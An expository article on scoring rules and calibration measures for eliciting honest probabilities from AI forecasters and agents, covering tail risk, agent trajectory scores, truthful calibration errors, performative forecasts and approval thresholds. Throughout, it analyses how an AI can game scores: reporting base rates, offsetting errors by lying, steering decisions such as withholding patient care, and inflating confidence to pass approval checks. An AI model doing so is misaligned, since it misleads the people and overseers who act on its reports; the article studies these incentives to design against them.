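Suppose a developer asks a forecaster how much a planned release will harm its users. In fact, 90% of users will suffer no harm, 9.5% will suffer 10 units and 0.5% will suffer 60.

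| Quantity | True value | Elicitable alone? | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm per user | 1.25 | Yes | Squared error |
| 99th percentile of harm | 10 | Yes | Pinball loss with α = 0.99 |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 35 | No | Joint score with the 99th percentile |
| Variance of harm across users | 25.9 | No | Joint score with the average, or a score that uses pairs of users |

The 99th percentile is the easiest measure of bad cases to reward, but it doesn't measure how severe they are. If the worst-off users suffered 600 units of harm instead of 60, the percentile would still be 10, while the mean of the worst 1% would rise from 35 to 305. Under the joint score, a forecaster who reports the correct percentile but gives that mean as 10 instead of 35 raises the expected penalty from 4.56 to 5.80. The score penalizes this understatement only on average, though. A sample of 400 users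 will contain about two who suffer the worst harm, and the actual penalty depends heavily on whether it contains none, two or four.

Ziegel showed that expectiles are the only single elicitable numbers that also meet the standard requirements for a coherent risk measure, including that combining two positions never adds risk. An expectile is the report that minimizes expected squared error when misses on one side are weighted more heavily. If outcomes above the report count 99 times as much as those below, the expectile in this example is about 20.6. It responds to severity, but it is much harder to explain to a decision-maker than the mean of the worst 1%.

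### Worst cases and most likely values

The greatest harm that any user could suffer, 60 in the example, satisfies Osband's condition, because if two distributions have the same maximum, so does every mixture of them. Yet the maximum isn't elicitable. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) gives a general argument that covers this case.

Suppose one distribution has a worst case of 10 and another has a worst case of 60. Any mixture that includes the second has a worst case of 60. As the second's share grows from 0 to 1, the difference in expected penalty between reporting 10 and reporting 60 changes linearly, from favouring 10 to favouring 60. At some share in between, the two reports have the same expected penalty even though only 60 is correct, so the score can't be strictly consistent.

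Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, such tail properties have infinite elicitation complexity, so no finite set of elicitable numbers is enough to determine them. Even if the forecaster reports the entire distribution and the developer uses a proper scoring rule, a forecast can come as close as you like to the best expected score and still be arbitrarily wrong about the tail. For example, if a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million and the forecaster reports zero, the expected Brier score worsens by only 10⁻¹². Training on average scores is therefore a poor way to get honest reports about the worst thing a model might do.

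The mode, or most likely value, is elicitable when there are finitely many possible answers. The scoring rule is a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode isn't elicitable on a continuous scale if the outcome can have any probability density. According to *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021), the mode was the first quantity known to pass Osband's condition without being elicitable. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018) showed in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* that the mode also can't be computed from any short list of well-behaved quantities.

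A developer can instead fix a width and ask for the midpoint of the interval of that width most likely to contain the outcome. A penalty of 1 when the outcome falls outside the interval around the reported midpoint elicits this answer, but Frongillo and Kash suspect that the score would be hard to optimize in practice.

### What AUROC elicits

Many evaluation metrics score a set of reports together instead of penalizing each one separately, but a developer can still ask which reports score best. AUROC, for example, depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring them all or rescaling them to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves it unchanged. Reporting the true probabilities maximizes expected AUROC, but so does reporting any other numbers in the same order. A developer who rewards a forecaster for AUROC therefore elicits a ranking of the cases, but can't tell from it whether a score of 0.9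 means a 90% probability.

The ECE doesn't elicit even an order, since always reporting the overall frequency is enough for perfect calibration.

### A proper score for agents

AI agents work in many steps, and a person supervising one may want a running estimate of whether it will succeed. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, propose the Trajectory Proper Score (TPS) for such estimates. At each step t, the agent reports a probability F_t that the task will eventually succeed. The true value is

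q_t = P(Y = 1 | H_t),

where Y is 1 for success and H_t is everything the agent has seen and done so far. If someone restarted the same agent from that point many times, q_t would be the share of runs that succeeded. It can fall after a mistake and rise again after a recovery. The score for a whole run is

TPS = Σ w_t S(F_t, Y),

where S is any strictly proper score, with its sign set so that higher is better, and the w_t are positive weights chosen in advance.

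The theorem is that reporting q_t at every step is the only way to get the best expected TPS. Given the history at step t, the final outcome is a coin flip with probability q_t, so any other report at that step loses some score on average. The total expected loss is a weighted sum of the losses at each step, and it is zero only if every one of them is zero. The theorem holds however the steps depend on one another, but it assumes that the agent's behaviour is fixed.

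The default weights can reward untruthful reports. For a run of T steps, they are w_t = 2(T − t + 1)/(T(T + 1)), which favours early steps, and Raghu and colleagues set T to the actual length of finished runs. The theorem requires weights that don't depend on the outcome, but a run's length often does. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success, and it succeeds in three steps or fails in nine. The first step then has a weight of 0.5 in successful runs and 0.2 in failed ones, so the first report with the best expected score is about 71% instead of 50%. Weights that depend only on the step number would avoid this bias. The bias matters more if a developer trains on the score than if it only compares forecasts.

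Other evaluations of agents combine the running estimates into one number, such as their average, and apply the Brier score to that. Raghu and colleagues show that this can reward exaggeration. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at the first step and either 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. Truthful reports average 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the true probability at the second step. An agent that reports 0.5 and then 0.9 or 0.1 averages 0.7 or 0.3, which matches that probability and so gets a better expected score. Scoring only the last report removes this incentive, but then the earlier reports have no effect on the score and can be anything.

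Raghu and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric matters in practice by running the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B on Tau2-Bench, where agents hold conversations and use tools. In the 201 runs with a clear result, the model succeeded 44.3% of the time, but its stated confidence was mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. They then recalibrated these numbers by fitting an S-shaped curve to the outcomes of half the runs and applying it to the other half. The three common values became about 33%, 34% and 47%.

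| Tau2-Bench forecasts | AUROC | TPS with log score | TPS with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.623 | −6.351 | −0.543 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 0.611 | −0.679 | −0.243 |
| Success rate of 44.3% at every step | 0.500 | −0.687 | −0.247 |

Recalibration greatly improved the TPS but barely changed the AUROC, which moved only because each half of the runs had its own curve. Much of the improvement on the log score comes from its severe penalty for false certainty, but the Brier version gives the same ranking. By both scores, the recalibrated forecasts were hardly better than repeating the overall success rate. The researchers also applied five different distortions to the probabilities while keeping the ranking fixed. The ranking metrics therefore stayed the same, but the TPS varied by 5.7 points. All these experiments used one model and one way of running it as an agent.

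Some runs reach a step limit before anyone knows whether they would have succeeded. Leaving them out biases the evaluation towards easier tasks. For these runs, the exact version of the TPS gives each report the average of the scores it would get for success and for failure, weighted by the probability of each outcome at the stopping point. The scoring rule stays proper if the limit is fixed in advance, but not if a monitor stops runs because they seem to be failing.

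That probability is usually unknown, so Raghu and colleagues also offer a simple version that counts every unfinished run as a failure. This version elicits the probability that the agent will succeed within the limit, which is lower than the probability that it would succeed eventually. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 runs finished and 145 reached the limit of 30 steps. Including the unfinished runs raised the log-score TPS of the recalibrated confidence from −0.816 to −0.657, although the agent performed no better. The confidence in those runs was low, so counting them as failures added only small penalties. For the one set of forecasts that averaged above 50%, the same change lowered the score by 2.07.

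The researchers checked the assumption of failure on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. They resumed 100 runs that had reached the limit, up to ten times each, and kept the 87 with enough usable continuations. About 68% of those 87 runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time. For that 23%, a truthful forecast of eventual success would have scored badly under the simple version.

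## Calibration error as a target

A developer who wants a model to state reliable probabilities could train it directly to lower its expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose that n_k of N forecasts state the probability f_k, and that the event happens in a share o_k of them. Then

ECE = (1/N) Σ n_k |f_k − o_k|.

With unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero however unpredictable the events are, which makes ECE easier to interpret than a Brier score. But a model can also reach zero by making predictions that leave out most of its information.

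### The base-rate trick

Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right, the other half have a 10% chance, and the model can tell which are which. Its long-run ECE is zero if it reports these probabilities, but also if it reports 50% for every answer, because half of all its answers are right. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for the truthful reports and 0.25 for the constant one. The difference of 0.16 is the resolution lost by always reporting 50%.

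*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that binned calibration metrics can reward a model for collapsing to the average success rate in this way. A low ECE alone therefore can't show that a model's confidence tracks its success on individual cases. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used variants of the Brier score to train an agent to forecast its own success, and the agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Always stating the overall success rate would also have given a low ECE, but the agent's forecasts could identify, from its first step, which tasks it would fail.

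On a finite sample, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities can have a much higher expected calibration error (ECE) than one who always reports the same number. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are random numbers between 1/3 and 2/3. A truthful forecaster almost never reports the same number twice, so without bins each report forms its own group. The frequency in a group of one is either 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the report. The truthful forecaster's ECE is therefore at least 1/3, and on average it is about 0.48. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has a single large group, and with 1,000 cases their ECE averages only about 0.013. Even always reporting 0.51, which is miscalibrated, would give a much lower ECE than reporting the true probabilities.

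Bins reduce this problem but don't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that with n cases and m bins, the truthful forecaster's error is roughly proportional to √(m/n), while the constant forecaster's is proportional to 1/√n. With ten bins and 1,000 cases whose true probabilities are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, the truthful forecaster should expect an ECE of about 0.03 and the constant forecaster about 0.01.

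The same trick works against the other common calibration measures. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the average report never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. Consider the gap between the average report and the overall frequency of the event. For a constant report, this gap is the whole error. For varied reports, it is only a lower bound:

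- The ECE adds up the sizes of the errors in each group, so an overestimate in one group can't cancel an underestimate in another.
- The smooth calibration error takes the largest value over a family of functions η that includes the constants 1 and −1, and these already give the gap.
- The distance to calibration is how far the reports would have to move, on average, to become calibrated. Calibrated reports have the same average as the outcomes, so the reports have to move at least as far as the gap.

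### Completeness, soundness and truthfulness

Researchers now want a calibration measure to be complete, sound, and truthful. It is complete if the expected error of calibrated reports shrinks to zero as the sample grows, and sound if the expected error of miscalibrated reports does not. It is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected error on a sample of any size.

Squared error is truthful, since its average is the Brier score, but it isn't complete. Someone who reports 50% for fair coin flips is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, however many flips there are. Someone who reports 50% for events that happen 90% of the time gets the same score, so you can't tell from the score alone whether a forecaster is calibrated. The ECE and its relatives are complete and sound with suitable bins, but they aren't truthful.

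### Scoring a random half of the record

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the requirement of truthfulness for forecasters who report on one event at a time and see each outcome before the next report. An AI agent that learns how its earlier tasks went is in this position, so it can lie in a second way, by using later reports to offset earlier calibration errors.

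In one example, events come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin flip, the second never happens and the third always happens. A truthful forecaster reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 blocks, the frequency of heads will typically differ from 50% by two or three percentage points, and this chance difference counts towards the forecaster's calibration error.

A forecaster can sometimes lower their expected calibration error (ECE) by misreporting what they believe. Suppose they give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, then forecast a second event they know won't happen and a third they know will. Honest forecasts would leave some calibration error, because the coin flip would be the only event given 50%. To avoid this, the forecaster can report 50% for the second event if the coin lands heads, or for the third if it lands tails. Exactly half of the events given 50% then happen,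 so the ECE is zero. Haghtalab and colleagues show that for any independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a truthful forecaster's total smooth calibration error grows like the square root of the number of events, while some dishonest strategy keeps it far smaller.

The proposed fix keeps each event with probability one half, computes the smooth calibration error on the remaining events, and averages over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster balanced each coin flip with a false report on another event, but both events are kept only a quarter of the time, so the forecaster can no longer escape the sampling noise. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this subsampled error is complete and sound, and that the truthful forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable. Lying can still reduce the expected error, but by no more than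 that constant factor.

### Measures that protect decision-makers

A low calibration error doesn't always protect people who act on the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster reports 49.9% for a set of events that all happen and 50.1% for an equal number that don't. The reports are almost calibrated, since changing them all to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated. But a person who acts whenever the reported probability is above 50% makes the wrong choice every time.

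U-calibration error is the largest amount, under any proper score, by which the forecaster's total falls short of that of the best constant report chosen in hindsight. Truthful reports have the best expected value under each proper score separately, but *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that they don't necessarily minimize the largest shortfall. In one of its examples, half of the events have a probability of 20% and the other half 80%, and the forecaster gets a lower error by reporting 40% and 60%.

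To see why, suppose there are 1,000 events of each kind and 215 of the less likely ones happen. A person with a threshold of 21% who received truthful reports will regret not acting on those events. Had the forecaster reported 40%, this person would have acted every time and had no regret. A person with a threshold of 41% wouldn't have acted on those events, and bad luck is very unlikely to make them regret it because the frequency of 21.5% is so far below their threshold. The exaggerated uncertainty does harm a person with a threshold of 30%, who now acts on events with a probability of only 20%. But the measure doesn't count this harm, because the best constant report would also have led that person to act every time.

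Qiao and Zhao prove that this conflict is partly unavoidable. A calibration measure that is complete and always bounds decision-makers' regret can't also be truthful, even approximately, for every sequence of events. Their proof uses an adversary who sets each event's probability after seeing the earlier outcomes. The adversary has to control these probabilities very precisely, so adding a little random noise to them defeats its strategy.

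The subsampled step calibration error is designed for such noisy settings. For each threshold α, it sums the differences between outcomes and reports over all reports at or below α. It then takes the largest of these sums in absolute value and averages over random selections of events, as before. The measure is an upper bound on regret, and it is truthful up to a constant factor when the events are independent. When each probability contains noise on a scale c, the factor grows only like √log(1/c), plus a small additive term.

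### Averaged two-bin calibration error

Exact truthfulness is possible when the forecaster makes all the reports before seeing any outcomes, and the outcomes are independent. This describes an ordinary test in which a model states a probability for each of T unrelated questions. Hartline and colleagues split the reports r_t at a boundary s, add up the errors on each side, square both totals, and average over all boundaries from 0 to 1:

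ATB = average over s of (1/T²) [ (Σ_{r_t < s} (r_t − y_t))² + (Σ_{r_t ≥ s} (r_t − y_t))² ].

They call this the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). The proof that it is truthful needs only the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add up. For any boundary, the total error in one bin is

Σ (r_t − y_t) = Σ (r_t − p_t) + Σ (p_t − y_t),

where p_t is the true probability. The first sum on the right is the forecaster's bias. The second is luck, with a mean of zero and a variance of Σ p_t(1 − p_t). The expected square of the total is therefore the squared bias plus this variance. Every question falls into exactly one of the two bins, so the variances always add up to the same amount, wherever the boundary lies and whatever the forecaster reports. Averaging over boundaries gives

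E[ATB(r, y)] = ATB(r, p) + (1/T²) Σ p_t(1 − p_t).

ATB(r, p) is the same formula with true probabilities in place of outcomes. It is never negative, and it is zero when the reports are truthful. The forecaster can't change the last term, so no reports can have a lower expected error than truthful ones.

An ordinary squared calibration error fails because it divides each bin's squared total by the number of cases in that bin. Each bin then adds a similar amount of noise however many cases it holds, so a forecaster can reduce the total noise by putting all the reports in one bin. Dividing every bin's squared total by the same T² removes this advantage, as would using bins that always hold equal numbers of cases.

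ATB is also complete and sound. Hartline and colleagues show that it is at least 2/9 of the square of the smooth calibration error and at most six times the smooth calibration error, so the two reach zero together.

### Many possible answers

Lu and colleagues extend the method to questions with more than two possible answers. The same proof works if the developer computes a squared error of this kind for each answer and averages the results. The proof fails for the most common test of language models and image classifiers, which checks only the probability of the top answer, because the model's report determines which answer is on top and therefore which event is scored.

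Suppose a question has five possible answers with true probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. If the model reports these probabilities, its top answer is the first one, and chance contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the expected squared error. If it instead reports 20% for every answer and the tie-breaking rule selects the second one, its confidence still matches that answer's true probability, but chance contributes only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The model therefore gets a lower expected error with an answer that is less likely to be correct.

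Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the error rate divided by n, the number of questions. On the same scale as before, the penalty is now 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 for the truthful report and 0.16 + 0.80 = 0.96 for the evasive one. In general, the penalty for a correct confidence of c is 1 − c², the same as under the joint score that rewards a model for both choosing the most likely answer and reporting its probability.

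They also tested whether truthful measures give more stable comparisons. They trained nine image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, saved versions throughout training, and recalibrated each version with a single adjustable parameter. The more accurate versions had lower errors under the truthful measures regardless of the number of bins, while under the usual measures they could look better or worse calibrated depending on that number.

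This stability arises because each truthful measure ranks calibrated models in the same order as a proper score does. For a calibrated model, the measure's expected value is that proper score divided by n. Lu and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because these models are often too poorly calibrated.

### Sequential forecasts

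Haghtalab and colleagues had left open whether exact truthfulness was possible for a forecaster who sees earlier outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure for sequential forecasts can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even when the outcomes are independent.

The simplest version of the argument uses n fair coin flips followed by n events that are certain to happen. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every flip lands tails. A truthful forecaster's record then shows n reports of 50% for events that did not happen, followed by n reports of 100% for events that did, so it looks badly miscalibrated. A forecaster who keeps reporting 50% has a perfectly calibrated record, because exactly half of the 2n events happened. Any measure that favours calibrated records must give the second record a better score. So the best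 strategy is to tell the truth unless every flip lands tails, and in that case to lie by still reporting 50%. This version assumes that the measure ignores the order of the events. The full proof drops that assumption by changing a record one report at a time until it reaches a step where lying improves the score.

Gokul and colleagues construct nearly truthful measures, under which chances to gain by lying are so rare that the expected gain can be exponentially small. They take a measure such as the smooth calibration error, count only the part that exceeds a small allowance for sampling noise, and add the average squared error with a small weight. Both the allowance and the weight shrink as the number of forecasts grows.

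For example, both can equal one divided by the fourth root of the number of forecasts, which is about 0.03 for a million forecasts. If a forecaster's smooth calibration error is below 0.03, the repaired measure penalizes only squared error, at about 3% of its usual weight, which makes it a scaled-down Brier score.

### How little truthfulness rewards information

A truthful measure gives a forecaster no incentive to report the base rate instead of the truth, but its incentive to report the truth may still be weak. For ATB, the decomposition shows exactly how strong that incentive is.

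A constant report r puts every case into the same bin, wherever the boundary is. Its expected error therefore exceeds the truthful forecaster's by (1/T²)(Σ (r − p_t))². This excess is zero if r equals the average true probability in the sample. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, two cases have probabilities of 25% and 75%, and always reporting 50% has the same expected error as reporting the truth, 0.09375.

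More realistically, r is the base rate of the population from which the cases are drawn. Then Σ (r − p_t) is a sum of T independent deviations with a mean of zero, and its expected square is T times the variance of the true probabilities. The expected cost of reporting only the base rate is therefore

Var(p)/T.

In the example with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. With 1,000 cases, the penalty for hiding everything the forecaster knows about individual cases is only 0.00016. The table compares this with the penalty for a forecaster who distinguishes the two kinds of case but reports probabilities two percentage points too high for both.

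| Reports | Expected Brier score | Expected ATB, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (true) | 0.0900 | 0.00009 |
| 50% for every case | 0.2500 | 0.00025 |
| 92% and 12% | 0.0904 | 0.00033 |

The slightly biased forecaster does almost as well as the truthful one and far better than the constant one on the Brier score, but it does worst of the three on ATB. Even comparing the truthful and constant forecasters by ATB is unreliable on a single sample, because chance affects ATB by more than the expected difference between them. The constant forecaster gets the lower ATB error in about 37% of large samples, although the truthful one practically always gets the better Brier score on those same samples.

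The general pattern comes from expanding the square of a sum of T errors, which contains T squares and T(T − 1) products of different errors. The squares add up to the Brier score, and the products measure long-run miscalibration. For T independent cases, the expected ATB is therefore

(1/T) × expected Brier score + (1 − 1/T) × long-run ATB.

With 1,000 cases, the part that rewards information has a weight of only one in a thousand. Multiplying the whole measure by 1,000 wouldn't help, because the penalty for miscalibration would grow by the same factor. The measure Gokul and colleagues propose does better because its squared-error term has a larger weight. With a million forecasts, hiding the difference between 90% and 10% would add a penalty of about 0.005 under their example settings, compared with 0.00000016 under ATB.

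If a developer trained a model on ATB, the batch size would determine how strongly training rewarded probabilities more informative than the base rate. With one case per batch, ATB is exactly the Brier score, but this reward would weaken as batches grew. A developer who wants informative probabilities should therefore train on a proper score and use ATB only to check calibration.

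## Reports that change the outcome or win approval

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the report doesn't influence the outcome and the forecaster gains nothing from it besides the score. The first condition fails when people act on the forecast. The second fails when an AI agent must report high confidence before it is allowed to act.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

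Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI model's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run. If the paper prints 50%, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 50%. If it prints 95%, so many rush to withdraw their money that the chance becomes 95%. Either forecast would be accurate once published, but the 95% forecast gets a better score. An accurate forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, and lower is better. A model that optimizes the score will therefore forecast 95%, even if everyone would rather avoid a run.

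Forecasts that influence what they predict are called performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write f(q) for the probability of the event once the forecaster has published q. A forecast is a fixed point if f(q) = q, as both bank forecasts are. They then ask whether proper scores at least reward fixed points, and the answer is almost never. The expected Brier score for publishing q is

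(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

At a fixed point the first term is zero, and a tiny change in q barely raises it. The second term changes at the rate f′(q)(1 − 2f(q)), so the forecaster can gain by moving slightly away from the fixed point unless a small change in its report doesn't affect the probability there or the probability is exactly 50%.

For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance when the forecast is 80%, and each four-point increase in the forecast raises the chance by one point. The only fixed point is 80%, with an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of 95% gets the best expected score, about 0.149, but it raises the chance to only 83.75%, so it is 11.25 points too high. For the Brier score with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this error can't exceed the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. Here that limit is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125,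 which equals the error.

They also prove that the problem arises under any smooth strictly proper score, not just the Brier score. If f is a randomly drawn smooth function, the best report has no chance of being a fixed point unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best report under the Brier score differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average (the square root of the summed squared differences).

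With two outcomes, a specially designed score can make the error as small as the developer likes. But its stakes grow exponentially along the probability scale, so a model trained on it might learn to be precise near 67% but imprecise near 50%. The score would also still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

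Changing the training procedure can help more. The model adjusts its forecast to fit the outcomes that its last forecast produced, treating them as given. The developer then publishes the new forecast, collects new outcomes and repeats the process. The model is never rewarded for making events more predictable, and under suitable conditions the process settles on a fixed point, a forecast that matches the outcomes it produces. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated retraining would lead to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. The final forecast is honest either way, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank probably fails.

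### When a forecast decides the action

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate, because any forecast above 70% brings the care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is exactly 70%, which leaves the patient without extra care. It scores 0.13, compared with 0.65 for a forecast of 90%.

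The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each option, but it will see the outcome of only the option it chooses, so it can score only that forecast. If the model honestly reports a 90% risk without care and 20% with it, the hospital provides care and the expected score is 0.16. If the model claims that the risk with care is 95%, the hospital withholds care and never finds out that this forecast was false. It scores only the honest forecast of 90%, which has a better expected score of 0.09.

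Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision-maker with one forecaster can't avoid this conflict by choosing a better score, if the score treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. Later work relaxed one or the other assumption.

Chen and co-authors showed in 2011 that randomizing the decision restores honesty. Suppose the hospital provides care with probability d, which may depend on the forecasts, and divides the score by the probability of whatever it ends up doing. The expected total is then

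d · (S₁/d) + (1 − d) · (S₂/(1 − d)) = S₁ + S₂,

where S₁ and S₂ are the expected scores of the forecasts with and without care. The probability d cancels out, so the model can't gain by steering the decision. But the hospital must sometimes withhold care that it expects to save a life. If it does so for one patient in 1,000, it must also multiply that patient's score by 1,000, so the scores become very noisy and training needs far more data.

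Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, keep the decision deterministic and give the forecaster a stake in the result. The forecaster recommends an option and reports its expected value m to the decision-maker. A simple version of their scheme pays

m · y − m²/2,

where y is the value that the decision-maker actually obtains. If the option's true expected value is μ, the best report is m = μ, which earns μ²/2 on average. That amount increases with μ as long as values are positive, so the forecaster should recommend the best option. With y = 1 for survival and 0 for death, recommending care and reporting 80% earns 0.32, while recommending no care and reporting 10% earns 0.005. This payment equals half a point for each survivor minus half the Brier score, and the bonus for survival outweighs the gain from making deaths predictable.

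The stake limits what else the decision-maker can learn. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from the recommendation, such a scheme can strictly reward the forecaster for truthfully reporting only the expected value of the option's outcome. If the hospital also distinguished full recovery from survival with a disability, it could elicit the average value of the outcomes but not the probability of each. It would also have to assign a number to each outcome, which is difficult for many of the tasks people give to AI.

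### Competing forecasters

Hudson's own remedy, published at the AAAI conference, uses at least two forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Withholding care still makes deaths easier to predict, but this raises the scores of two equally accurate forecasters by the same amount, so neither gains. A forecaster gains only by being more accurate than the others about the option the hospital takes.

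The hospital also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. One that works is to believe the lowest risk reported for each option. Suppose one forecaster claims that the risk with care is 95% and the other truthfully reports 20%. The hospital uses the 20% figure and provides care, and the first forecaster's expected Brier score is worse than the second's by 0.75², or about 0.56. If a forecaster instead claimed that the risk without care was only 10%, the hospital would withhold care, but that forecaster's expected score would be worse than an honest rival's by 0.8², or 0.64.

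Hudson proves that with this rule the decision-maker takes the truly best option in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports where no forecaster would gain by changing only their own. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum scores of this form make that possible. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the rule guarantees strict honesty only about the option taken.

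Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A random neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Training adjusted each forecast partly based on how it affected the decision. Ordinary training on past data doesn't do this directly, but Hudson argues that a model could still learn to manipulate decisions, for example by searching for the forecast with the best expected score.

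Under the ordinary log score, forecasts for the chosen actions became very accurate, but average accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy kept rising, as did the decision-maker's results. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than just removing the incentive for it. This is encouraging, but the environment was so small that the two forecasters had nearly the same information, as the theory requires.

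### Agents that need approval

An AI agent may have to state its confidence before it acts, and software blocks the action if that confidence is too low. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study what happens when training rewards both accurate confidence and approval.

Suppose the software approves any action with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, and approval is worth 0.05 on the scale of the Brier score. An agent with a true success probability of 0.7 can report 0.8 instead. This worsens its expected Brier score by 0.1² = 0.01 but gains 0.05, so the agent does better overall by overstating its confidence. The same holds for any true probability p below 0.8 where (0.8 − p)² is less than 0.05, which covers the range from about 0.58 to 0.8. Someone who sees a report of 80% therefore can't tell whether the true probability is close to 80% or close to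 58%.

Giving the Brier score more weight narrows this range but never eliminates it. To shrink it to one percentage point, the developer would have to multiply that weight by 500. Checking the reports against outcomes is slow to reveal exaggerations, because detecting one of size Δ takes a number of outcomes proportional to 1/Δ².

Smooth bonuses can cause the same problem as sharp thresholds. If the agent is scored with the Brier score and receives a bonus h(r) for reporting r, its expected reward is h(r) − (r − p)² plus a term that the report can't change. The derivative at r = p is h′(p). For the truth to be the best report at every p, this must always be zero, so the bonus must be constant. The paper's abstract mentions only non-affine bonuses, whose graphs aren't straight lines, but its proposition covers any smooth bonus that isn't constant. For example, a straight-line bonus of 0.05r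 makes the best report 2.5 percentage points too high, unless that would take it above 100%.

The "trilemma" in the title is that an agent can't always choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and still receive approval if some of the most useful actions are less likely to succeed than the approval threshold requires. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since honest reports about those actions won't be approved. The result about incentives is more informative because it shows when training will reward exaggeration and by how much.

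The trilemma also depends on requiring the agent to report the true probability of success for each task. An agent can satisfy ordinary calibration with the base-rate trick, which is to report its average success rate every time. If half of its tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have a 70% chance, it always reports 82.5% and clears an 80% threshold even on the 70% tasks.

Dishonest reports can still lead to the right approvals. Suppose approval is worth 0.01 and the developer wants to approve tasks with at least an 80% chance of success. It can demand a report of at least 90%. An agent loses 0.01 by exaggerating ten points, so it will do so only if the true chance is at least 80%. The approvals are then correct, although every task between 80% and 90% gets a report of 90%. If approval is worth 0.05, this method would need a threshold of 102%. Even if the developer demanded a report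 of 100%, agents with a true chance of about 78% would gain by claiming it.

Lovén and colleagues tested these predictions in 540 configurations without training a model. They drew up to 32 answers from the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B to each of 100 arithmetic, factual and coding tasks, and computed each answer's confidence from its token probabilities. They selected the answer with the highest reward, which combined the Brier score with a bonus for clearing the threshold. The configurations differed in the number of answers, the bonus size, the threshold and the random seed.

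Without a bonus, selecting from 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with a single answer. Adding the largest bonus raised the Brier score of the selected answers by 41%. At a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the confidences selected on hard tasks were less than 0.1 above the threshold, compared with 19% for single answers. The pattern was the same in two other open-weight models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

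The direction of these results is unsurprising because the researchers built the bonus into the selection rule. The experiment shows that a model's answers vary enough in confidence for such a rule to exploit, but not that reinforcement learning would teach a model to exaggerate. The researchers abandoned an earlier version that used the confidence the model stated in words, because 93% of the selected answers claimed 100% confidence and the rest claimed 95%.

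Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which reduce the agent's autonomy somewhat. One is to fix in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and hand the rest to a trusted person or a stronger model. The agent would still gain by exaggerating, so the researchers have to assume that something enforces honest reports.

The other remedy is to have one part of the system choose the action and a separate critic, rewarded only for accuracy, supply the confidence. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, provided the critic has as much information about the chance of success as the agent does. Even small errors matter near the approval threshold, because the share of tasks wrongly approved there grows in proportion to the size of the critic's errors.

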